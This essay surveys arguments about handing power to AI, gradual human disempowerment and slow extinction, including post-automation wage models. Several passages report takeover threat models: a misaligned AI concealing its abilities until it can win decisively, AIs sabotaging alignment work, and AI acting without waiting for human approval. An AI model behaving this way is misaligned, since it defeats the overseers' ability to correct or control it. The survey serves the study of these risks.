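The alternative to rule by AI might also be rule by a few powerful people. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* compares the two and describes today's AI systems as "humble, open-minded, cooperative, kind", while a dictator with an army of obedient machines might be none of these. One commenter adds that extinction could be better than life under rulers willing to inflict severe suffering. But today's systems work for people who can retrain or replace them, so their good behaviour is only weak evidence of how a system would behave if nobody had that power.

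It is unclear how many people hold this view. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Connor Williams, 2026) reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover, with a higher share inside the AI companies. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the idea a "silent consensus", but says the people who hold it don't always think it is good. Some of them may therefore be predicting a handover rather than supporting one.

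### Objections to a handover

Teslo objects that even the happy version leaves people as comfortable dependants in a civilization they no longer direct. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to such an arrangement. She also finds no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another.

In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) argues that full alignment is impossible in principle. Zhou thinks that people, groups and AI systems all consist of competing wills, so there is no single human will for a ruler to carry out. Zhou also argues that a permanent settlement would have permanent losers, who would be right to reject it, and writes "I do not consent" about the whole project.

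This objection is strong against a ruler that claims to give everyone what they want, but weaker against one with a more limited role. A constitution also frustrates some people permanently, and most of them accept it because it protects them from worse. An AI that only kept the peace and prevented extinction might be acceptable to people with very different aims. Unlike a constitution, however, the kind of handover Alexander describes couldn't be amended.

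Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, agrees that a handover is not a good solution but doubts that anyone has a better one. As far as he can tell, every alternative is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. He thinks most AI companies know how unpopular a handover is and talk vaguely about democracy, hoping to work something out later.

His main example is a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control with the help of AI. Aligned systems would monitor the others and stay far enough ahead to prevent any misaligned system from becoming powerful enough to endanger the world. Barak thinks people would quickly lose control on the current path. His plan needs a limit on the speed of AI progress, and he doesn't know of a good way to set or enforce one.

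The instability comes from the competition described in earlier sections. A company that waits for human approval is slower than one that doesn't, and the same is true of armies. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, as saying that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations keep giving more of themselves over to AI because doing so brings success. Mowshowitz has shown that the existing proposals have gaps, but not that every possible proposal must fail. People have kept other dangerous technologies under imperfect control for decades, although none of those technologies could think for the people controlling them.

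### The argument over Anthropic

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, November 25, 2026), Madison Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic.

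Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in humans, perhaps based on human values. But he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An old company slide that came out in a lawsuit described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

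Amodei replied the same day. Amanda Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished government by AI, which he opposes, from AI that does particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reports that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different.

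Not everyone believed the denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. But Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public, and doubts that the slide went through full company approval.

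Most of the remarks Mills quotes are about tasks and fit Amodei's distinction. The remark about distributing resources doesn't fit as well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But Amodei described this as one possible future and did not call for it.

The distinction gives little protection against gradual disempowerment. Drafting a regulation, assessing a claim for benefits and advising a minister on a budget are all tasks. People could delegate each of them for good reasons, as they delegate driving, and find after twenty years that AI governed the country although nobody had decided that it should. The Straits Times reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, was already writing more than 90 percent of the company's code in September 2026. Amodei sees some of this danger, since he has suggested limits on AI's ability to build more powerful AI by itself.

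### Whether a handover would prevent slow extinction

If it worked, handing power to an AI could prevent every kind of slow extinction. A single AI with lasting authority would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a sole decision-maker at the highest level, so it could end the competition that pushes people aside. It could reserve farmland for people, pay them a permanent income and defend them against other machines, and companies could not lobby it to stop. If too few people wanted children, it could raise children itself.

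The outcome would then depend on the AI's goals, and even a benevolent AI might not preserve humanity. Shiller addresses his argument to anyone who cares impartially about well-being. A ruling AI that cared in this way, and believed its successors could have better lives than humans, might conclude that humanity should gradually die out. It could bring this about without hurting anyone, by making life without children a little more attractive with each generation. To rule this out, people would have to give the AI a special loyalty to humans, which Alexander's prompt doesn't specify.

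Even an AI that began with the right loyalty might not keep it. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that it comes to want something incompatible with human survival. The chance of this happening at least once in a thousand years is about 63 percent. If people could notice and undo nine out of ten such failures, the chance of one they couldn't undo in that time would be just under 10 percent. Human government also has dangers, including nuclear war, so a permanent handover could still be safer if it removed more risk than it added. But a handover that people could revoke would be safer still, as long as they didn't revoke it by mistake.

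To revoke a handover to AI, people would need the legal right to do so, reliable information that didn't come from the AI, enough skill to run things without it, and physical control of the computers. A would-be dictator would want the same control, so some supporters of a handover might prefer that nobody had it. People would also need to know how much they had already handed over. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants AI companies to tell governments how much of their own development work AI is now doing.

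## The view that a slow extinction is unlikely

The arguments for slow extinction assume that people mostly go along with their own displacement, that their AI systems don't help them prevent it, and that no faster disaster comes first. Critics dispute each assumption. Their objections are partly in tension, because slow progress in AI would give people more time to resist, while fast progress would make it more likely that some other disaster comes first.

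### Society would push back

Jedlička makes the fullest case that people would resist. He thinks Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes in detail how machines affect society but mostly leaves out how people shape the machines. He calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and people adapt to it. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as opening a door that people can choose whether to go through.

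People decide whether to resist AI based on what they believe about it, which may not be accurate. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if the real cause was bad management, just as depositors who think a bank is about to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

Beliefs like these can grow into rival political movements. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, facing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or independence to it. Earlier examples of such resistance include the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and the rioters who attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. This time many of the displaced workers would be highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

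Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. Early decisions can be very hard to reverse, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over track width. Decisions about AI, such as whether developers release their models for anyone to modify, could last as long. He thinks the European Union may cushion job losses better than the United States, and that China's Communist Party will keep tight control over how AI spreads. For disempowerment to be global, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, people would have to lose control under all of these systems, unless the country that automated fastest came to dominate the rest.

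His last mechanisms are psychological. He cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for security when their mothers were away. People who grow up with such machines might defend them. But people also show reactance, an urge to win back a freedom they feel they are losing. Someone whose AI system keeps telling them what to eat, buy and study might come to hate it.

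Jedlička's main new idea is the "social singularity", a rupture that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence takes off and transforms society. Suppose most voters become convinced that machines will take every job within five years. Unions strike, parliaments close data centres and investors pull out, so nobody builds the machines and the prediction turns out to be false. The same prediction could instead speed up AI development if governments responded by racing each other.

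All this makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't make the future safe, and Jedlička doesn't claim it does. A failed uprising can strengthen the people it was meant to remove. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt, and that societies' past success in correcting their mistakes may be partly luck. Several of his mechanisms could even prolong a decline, since loyalists, emotional attachment and irreversible early decisions all protect the existing arrangement. He gives no probabilities and doesn't specify when resistance would win.

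The timing of resistance probably matters a great deal. Mowshowitz points out that people's ability to rebel physically helps restrain governments, and he expects that ability to fade as machines take over. Suppose people's anger is proportional to the share of influence they have lost, L, and their capacity to act on it is proportional to the share they still have. Resistance is then proportional to L(1 − L), which is 0.09 when people have lost a tenth of their influence, 0.25 when they have lost half, and 0.09 again when they have lost nine-tenths. In this simple model, opposition weakens once people have lost more than half their influence, even though their anger keeps growing.

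### Loyal AI would warn people

In online discussions of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and others argued that if AI systems were really loyal to individual people, they would start working on the problem on those people's behalf. Duvenaud called this an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed.

Suppose everyone has an adviser more capable than the best human lawyers and economists. A shareholder asks whether a proposed change to the company will cost shareholders their control, and votes against it when the adviser says it will. A minister asks whether a new way of running a department will cost ministers theirs. Both only need to want to keep their own power, even if they don't care about humanity. The adviser can also copy any strategy that works for a rival, so its owner should be able to keep roughly the share of wealth and influence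 they started with.

The argument is most convincing when applied to the most powerful people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. They would want truthful AI and could get it, so it is hard to see how someone like Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would lose power without noticing. They are also few enough to negotiate with each other, and they would do so repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep.

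Suppose two countries agree to limit automation, and each gains 3 units a year while both keep the agreement. A country that breaks it gains 5 units that year, but the other retaliates, and both get only 1 unit a year from then on. If δ is the chance that the contest continues for another year, keeping the agreement yields an expected total of 3/(1 − δ) units and breaking it yields 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is better whenever δ is above 0.5.

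Most agreements between countries would easily pass that test. An agreement about AI might not, because a country that got a year ahead might be able to dominate the others permanently. It would then have little reason to fear retaliation, and its loyal adviser might have to admit that cheating was the better choice.

Duvenaud replies that loyal advisers can still be caught in a race that none of their owners wants. He thinks the crux is whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, and he isn't certain which. He imagines neighbouring communities in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a settlement, or they might compete to be the first to make a threat they can't withdraw. A community with a less sophisticated diplomat might also reject a complicated power-sharing deal for fear of losing out in the end.

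In his analogy, monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city, and some of them have human representatives who sincerely work for them. Other humans work only for themselves and get richer faster, so the representatives become a small, weak group. Taxes and offers for the land keep rising until even the monkeys with investments have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent.

This assumes that most humans in the city don't work for a monkey. If every human worked for a monkey, the monkeys would own the city as well as the forest. The analogy therefore supports Duvenaud only if a lot of AI ends up serving no particular person. Mowshowitz expects this to happen even if everyone starts with a superintelligence that obeys only its user, because owners who want results will stop making it wait for their approval.

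How much this matters depends on whether staying in charge sets a company back once or every year. If the company loses a tenth of its resources once, it stays a tenth smaller than its rivals but otherwise keeps up. If it falls behind by 5 percent every year, it will be 60 percent of a rival's size after ten years and about 8 percent after fifty. Critics of the paper can reasonably hope for a single setback, because an owner could let a loyal AI make every business decision and still decide what to do with the profits. But the owner would have to be sure that the AI was loyal, and might have to check again with every new version.

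Advisers would also differ in quality. An ordinary person might have one cheap adviser, while a government might have thousands of better ones working towards the same goal. Even good advice wouldn't give bargaining power to someone who owns nothing and whose work nobody needs. Loyal advisers would therefore protect the powerful much better than everyone else. They would make it less likely that every human loses control, but they could leave most people dependent on those who keep it.

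People might also prefer not to hear the truth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to make the best case against its own position. Its scenario has about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds more that adapt their models. Most users choose AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers. A minority still buys truthful AI, but everyone else treats its warnings as an attack on their status. The minority also has moral objections to much of what AI is doing, so they start fewer AI companies and their share of the economy shrinks.

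In that world, AI is slightly misaligned but does not aim to seize power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this is unlikely to last, because companies would have millions of superintelligent systems work on alignment for years. If those systems were reasonably well aligned, they would probably make their successors better aligned. If they were badly aligned, they might sabotage the work, and the danger would then be an abrupt takeover.

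It also suggests waiting to address gradual problems until they appear, when people will understand them better and have powerful AI to help. Mowshowitz agrees that asking an aligned AI how to prevent disempowerment could work, but he wouldn't want it to be the main plan. Before asking, people might do something they couldn't undo, such as making extremely capable AI available to everyone.

### Something faster would come first

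The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has worked on alignment for two decades, expects a much quicker extinction. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that AI will surpass human ability, because computers have usually gone far beyond people soon after matching them at a task. A superintelligence would pursue goals persistently, since it couldn't otherwise complete long, difficult projects. But developers don't know how to give it the right goals, because their methods reward good behaviour, and a system can behave well for many reasons.

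An AI with almost any wrong goal would come into conflict with people over resources and control. It would also have good reason to hide its abilities, so MIRI expects it to make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could win decisively.

MIRI asks readers to picture, at a minimum, an AI equivalent to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than humans. They would do about two centuries of thinking every week, although they would still have to wait for some experiments. Such an AI might not need to attack anyone. If it built self-copying factories, their waste and heat could make the planet uninhabitable within months. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments don't respond aggressively and soon.

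If MIRI is right that abrupt extinction is likely, slow extinction is unlikely mainly because few futures would last long enough for it. If the chance of abrupt extinction is 90 percent and half of the remaining futures end in slow extinction, the chance of slow extinction is 5 percent. With the same assumption about the remaining futures, a 10 percent chance of abrupt extinction gives a 45 percent chance of slow extinction. Mowshowitz accepts this order of events and calls gradual disempowerment a "Phase 2" problem, which people will face only if they solve alignment and avoid the earlier disasters. MIRI's argument gives no reason to expect Phase 2 to go well.

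A review in Lawfare of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that the book's case depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman AI. MIRI compares a conflict with such an AI to playing chess against a computer, which even the best human players lose. But both sides in chess start with the same number of pieces, and even a very strong player can lose from a bad enough position. In a conflict with an AI, people would start with nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations.

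Gradual automation could give AI those missing pieces. MIRI itself warns that AI will become more entangled with the economy, which will make it harder to shut down. A misaligned system would have less left to seize if society had already handed much over to AI, so gradual automation could make a fast takeover more likely to succeed. This fits Duvenaud's prediction of a long decline that ends in a coup.

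### The pace of AI progress in 2026

A decline that lasts for decades also requires AI progress to be slow enough that nothing else overtakes it, but evidence from late 2026 suggests that progress is faster than that. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of tasks that a system completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours.

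If that pace continued, the time horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, and a 40-year career in about three and a half years. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human task times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, that would move the dates by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, though it could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

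AI is also speeding up the work of improving AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by a pace from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. METR guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 percent of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

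The estimate changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during that year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Previously, even the group member who expected the fastest progress had given only even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

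These forecasts can move quickly in either direction. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario. By July they had raised the figure to about 75 percent. In November, the group calculated from METR's estimate that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Much of that change comes from one heavily redacted assessment of a single company.

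### The case for a slower transition

METR also found large gaps in what AI can do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI on millions of coding and mathematics problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can check as quickly whether a new research direction or policy was a good idea. If running a company or a ministry depends mainly on this sort of judgment, time horizons for software may be a poor guide to when machines could take over.

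Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". For progress to keep accelerating, better AI has to provide more research labour, the labour has to produce more useful research, and the research has to produce better AI. Davidson thinks the second step could fail, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and more labour doesn't supply it. METR's finding rules out the view that this bottleneck is already severe, but it could still appear later.

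If judgment is hard to automate or computing power runs short, machines might take over people's work much more slowly, leaving time for a gradual loss of influence and also for the resistance that Jedlička expects. But even a transition lasting several decades would be short compared with the forecasts of falling birth rates, which run to 2300 and beyond. Extinction through falling birth rates therefore looks the most vulnerable to this objection, because it needs centuries in which neither AI nor anything else changes how people have and raise children. Gradual disempowerment needs much less time. Duvenaud grants that faster change would be a good objection to the paper's scenario, but Mowshowitz thinks people could lose control within a few years.

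Humanity could lose control quickly but die out slowly. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by the AI researcher known as Davidad that humanity could irrecoverably lose control within 1 to 5 years, through economic competition or psychological manipulation. In his estimate, extinction would take 10 to 20 years because robots are so difficult to build. On those figures, people could live for a decade or more, perhaps comfortably, after losing any ability to prevent extinction.

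## Whether people without economic value would still be provided for

People who had lost control of events could survive as long as they had food, shelter and energy. They could pay for these with wages, property income or state payments. Economists who model full automation mostly expect wages to shrink to a tiny part of total income, but they disagree about whether wages would fall in absolute terms. If wages did fall, people's survival would depend on how much of the machines' output reached them in other ways.

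### Comparative advantage

The usual reason for optimism about wages is David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or tend 10 gardens in an hour, while a person can write one report or tend one garden. In the time it takes to tend a garden, the machine could write 10 reports, but the person could write only one. Total output is therefore higher if the person gardens and the machine writes. An hour of human gardening saves six minutes of machine time, so somebody gains by paying for that hour as long as machine time is worth anything.

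The wage is therefore always above zero, but it also has a ceiling. If the machine rents for $5 an hour, six minutes of its time cost $0.50, and nobody would pay a person more than that for an hour of gardening. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year would earn at most $1,000. The World Bank's extreme poverty line was still $3 a day, or $1,095 a year, in September 2026, according to Our World in Data's *Share of population living in extreme poverty* (2026). The gardener would fall just below that line, or far below it with a child to support.

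*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) argues that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough food. When all workers were human, wages could not stay that low for long, because workers would starve and the resulting labor shortage would push wages back up. Machines need only power and parts, so competition with them can keep wages below what a person needs to survive. *AGI will not make labor worthless* also concedes that people with guaranteed work might not earn enough to eat.

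But a low wage in dollars doesn't always mean poverty. If the machines that push the wage down to $0.50 also make bread for a hundredth of today's price, $1,000 buys as much bread as $100,000 does now. Wages become too low to live on only if something people need stays expensive.

### What the models predict about pay

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) splits human work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Automation moves up the ranking over time. While some tasks still need people, machines make those people more productive, which raises wages. But automation also pushes people out of the tasks it reaches. Eventually the remaining tasks can't absorb everyone, some people have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns for the same work.

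| Scenario | How automation proceeds | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the last task |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

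The differences come from assumptions about whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty and how fast investment keeps up with automation. If there is a maximum, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. New machines raise wages as long as they need people to work alongside them, so wages in the last scenario recover once there are enough machines to make workers scarce again.

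With the settings that Korinek and Suh chose for these simulations, the wage "collapse" is a fall of nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 units to 0.5. The wage then stays at 0.5 while the economy grows by 18 percent a year.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In his model, AGI can do any work if it has enough computing power, and a person's wage settles at or below the cost of the computing power that would replace them. Since computing power keeps growing and human work doesn't, labour's share of income falls towards zero. If computers could do 100 times as much work as all of humanity, wages would make up at most about 1 percent of income. Yet Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce as much as they did before. If their wages in the AGI economy were lower than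 that, the economy would gain by letting them leave, so a competitive market can't keep wages that low.

The two results are compatible. Restrepo's starting economy has no computing power, and his model contains no other machinery, so his proof guarantees only that people will earn at least as much as they could without machines. In Korinek and Suh's simulation that amount is 0.5 units, and wages fall to exactly that level. Workers today earn far more than they could with their bare hands because they have trucks, tractors and factories, which still require people to run them. They could lose most of that extra income and Restrepo's proof would still hold.

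The zone would also need land and energy. Restrepo says his argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for finite resources, though he expects AGI to help expand their supply. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed resource, such as minerals, that earns 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario.

Barnett makes a similar argument about land. He writes total output as

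Y = A L^a K^b W^c, with a + b + c = 1,

where A is technology, L is the number of workers (human or artificial), K is capital and W is land. If workers and capital both multiply N times on the same land, the wage changes by a factor of N^(−c). Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put the share of world income that goes to natural resources at about 5 percent. With c at 0.05, even a million-fold expansion would only halve wages, and technology would cancel the loss by doubling productivity.

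Land therefore lowers wages slowly in this model. Barnett accepts that technology may raise wages for many years, but not forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In January 2025 he put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The 20-year figure must rest mainly on another bottleneck he describes, which is that AI workers could multiply much faster than the railways and factories they need to be productive.

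People might choose to keep some work human. Korinek and Suh find that enough "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. Restrepo is more doubtful, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. He thinks hospitality and live performance may remain human, but that pay in these jobs can't rise above the cost of a good enough substitute.

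*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) describes another way people could keep their economic value. People who are unusually good at coordinating a team can earn more than an AI that far exceeds them in every field, because they make the AI workers on the team more productive. But in the paper's illustration, their wages still fall as AI improves. A law that reserved certain jobs for humans would be more reliable than either taste or skill at coordination, for as long as the law lasted.

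### The comparison with horses

Horses are the standard example of workers replaced by machines. The economist Wassily Leontief used them in 1966 to show what might happen to people. In 1910 the United States still relied on horses for farming, transport and war, and by 1960 its horse population had fallen by 85 percent, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*.

The decline of horses came surprisingly late. According to the same essay, the railway reduced the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, so the number of horses in England kept growing for decades. Demand collapsed only when engines could also do the short trips. Past success in finding new work for people is similarly weak evidence that they will keep finding it once machines can do the new work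 too.

Albrecht objects in *You are not a horse* that the comparison assumes what it needs to prove, which is that AI will become a perfect substitute for people. If it does, any cost advantage leads to full automation. The objection is a good reason not to predict the end of wages from today's AI systems. It is weaker against the models above, which describe what would happen if AI did become such a substitute.

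The comparison between people and horses fails more clearly for survival than for wages. Horses became fewer because their owners had less reason to breed them, and horses owned nothing and had no say. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that people can own capital and vote for policies that spare them the same fate. People can also live without working, as children and pensioners already do. A population without wages could be in a position like that of pensioners, with its comfort depending on how much money it received and whether the payments continued.

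### Living on a small share

The pensions could be very generous. Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year for 8 billion people, or $12,500 each. If production then grew a thousandfold while people's share of income fell to 1 percent, the average person would receive $125,000 a year, ten times as much as before. A basic income of $50,000 a year for everyone would then cost 0.4 percent of production. Growth on that scale would take about 42 years at the 18 percent a year in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario.

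Many people could still be poor despite that average. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and Trammell and Patel report that 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. Many others have most of their wealth in a house, which contributes little to building robots or running data centres. If wages disappeared and governments did nothing, much of a rich country's population would have almost no income.

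Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare ways to prevent this. They expect computing hardware and robots to eventually earn nearly all income, so a lasting policy has to draw on that income. A government could tax capital and pay everyone a basic income that rises with capital income, or it could give everyone a stake in the capital itself. The first option is close to Moravec's universal pension. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, favour a tax-funded basic income.

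Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become politically easier while democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. They worry mainly that capital would move to avoid the tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. That country would hold twice as much of the capital as the other after about a decade if the return is 5 percent a year, but after only a year if it is 100 percent. They conclude that governments would have to coordinate to keep inequality down. But ending poverty in the example would take only 0.4 percent of production, and few investors would go to much trouble to avoid a tax that small.

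Even a high tax rate would raise very little if AI systems could own companies and keep the profits where no government could tax them. Growiec and colleagues note that some of the gains might go to AI systems that act for themselves, and that for a country's people this is no different from losing the income to foreigners.

### Land, energy and food

Even a generous basic income may not rent enough land to feed one person. Suppose that much land rents for $100 a year, or 0.8 percent of the average income of $12,500. If landowners still collect the same share of the economy after it grows a thousandfold, the rent rises to $100,000. That is 80 percent of the new average income of $125,000, and twice the basic income of $50,000. If people's share of the economy then fell from 1 percent to half a percent, the average person could no longer afford the land.

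In this example the rent grows as fast as production, so the size of the economy doesn't matter, only people's share of it. A basic income of a fixed sum would be dangerous in such a world, and even one that kept up with consumer prices in general might not keep up with the price of food.

Better technology could break the link by growing more food on less land, and rents may not rise as fast as in the example. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with one automated good and one resource in fixed supply. Automation raises the rent on the fixed resource only if total spending on the automated good falls. If that spending drops from 60 to 20 out of a total of 100 units, the remaining spending doubles from 40 to 80, and so does the rent. If the good halves in price and buyers buy twice as much, the rent doesn't change. But the model assumes that making the automated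 good takes no land, whereas data centres, solar panels and robot factories all need it.

Song also shows why it matters who owns the fixed resource. Suppose people have 1 percent of all other purchasing power but still own 60 percent of the land, and everyone divides their spare spending equally between land and other things. People could then afford to use 30.5 percent of the land, because they would receive the rents that would ruin them if they were only tenants. Keeping farmland under human ownership, and spreading that ownership widely, might therefore protect people better than a cash payment.

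Ownership helps only if courts and police enforce it, and a government that no longer depended on people's work might confiscate the land or impose the land tax that Duvenaud describes.

### States that live on oil

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI would leave governments and large companies, like the rentier states mentioned earlier, with little financial reason to invest in people. The name refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

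The record of these countries is very mixed. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each was then ruled by one autocrat for decades, and between 1995 and 2014 both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, because the president's circle kept most of the money. Norway did better than either, and its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

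Eibl and Hertog think autocrats share oil wealth when they fear a revolt, as in Oman. Norway shared its oil wealth because it was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. Drago and Laine think the resource curse would be stronger with AI than with oil, because oil states still need people to run the government and the army, and they have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. They also expect AI to close off Oman's route, since surveillance and armed drones would make revolts easy to prevent. That would leave Norway's route, which requires strong democratic institutions before the money arrives.

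Trammell and Patel are less pessimistic about people's bargaining power. They suggest that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as the ability to produce, and that AI may spread the ability to destroy more widely even as it removes the ability to produce.

These cases suggest that a government does not stop providing for people as soon as it can do without their work, but also that it will not necessarily provide for them just because doing so is cheap. Equatorial Guinea's rulers had the same $8,000 per person as Oman's but saved far fewer children's lives. Even so, child deaths in Equatorial Guinea more than halved. The worst oil states neglected their people but did not drive them to extinction. Those people could also still work for each other on land that the rulers had little use for, whereas with AI, machines might use that land.

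### The evidence so far

The labour share, the obvious measure to watch, can fall while pay rises. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that AI lowers the labour share once it can substitute for workers fairly easily, but lowers wages only if it can substitute for them much more easily. Between these two thresholds, workers receive a smaller share of total income, but total income grows enough to leave them better off.

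Most past automation seems to have been in that range. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16 percent of the growth in real US wages between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation would raise wages in all twelve industrialized countries they studied. This is good evidence about machines that still need workers, but the data end before the current generation of AI.

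Labour's future share of income depends heavily on whether automation creates new work for people. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the share falls as AI spreads, then settles at about 60 percent if new human tasks fully offset the automated ones, or about 40 percent if there are no new tasks. Trammell and Patel put labour's historical share in developed countries at between 60 and 80 percent. A share of 40 percent would be clearly below that range, but still very far from zero.

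As of September 2026, AI had not caused such a break. Growiec and colleagues call its economic effects disappointing so far, except in narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing, and they consider the full automation of human work a plausible future scenario. They attribute the delay to slow adoption and the time companies need to reorganize. They also cite a 2025 study that found AI development lowers the labour share across European regions, so the share may already be falling, as the pessimists expect.

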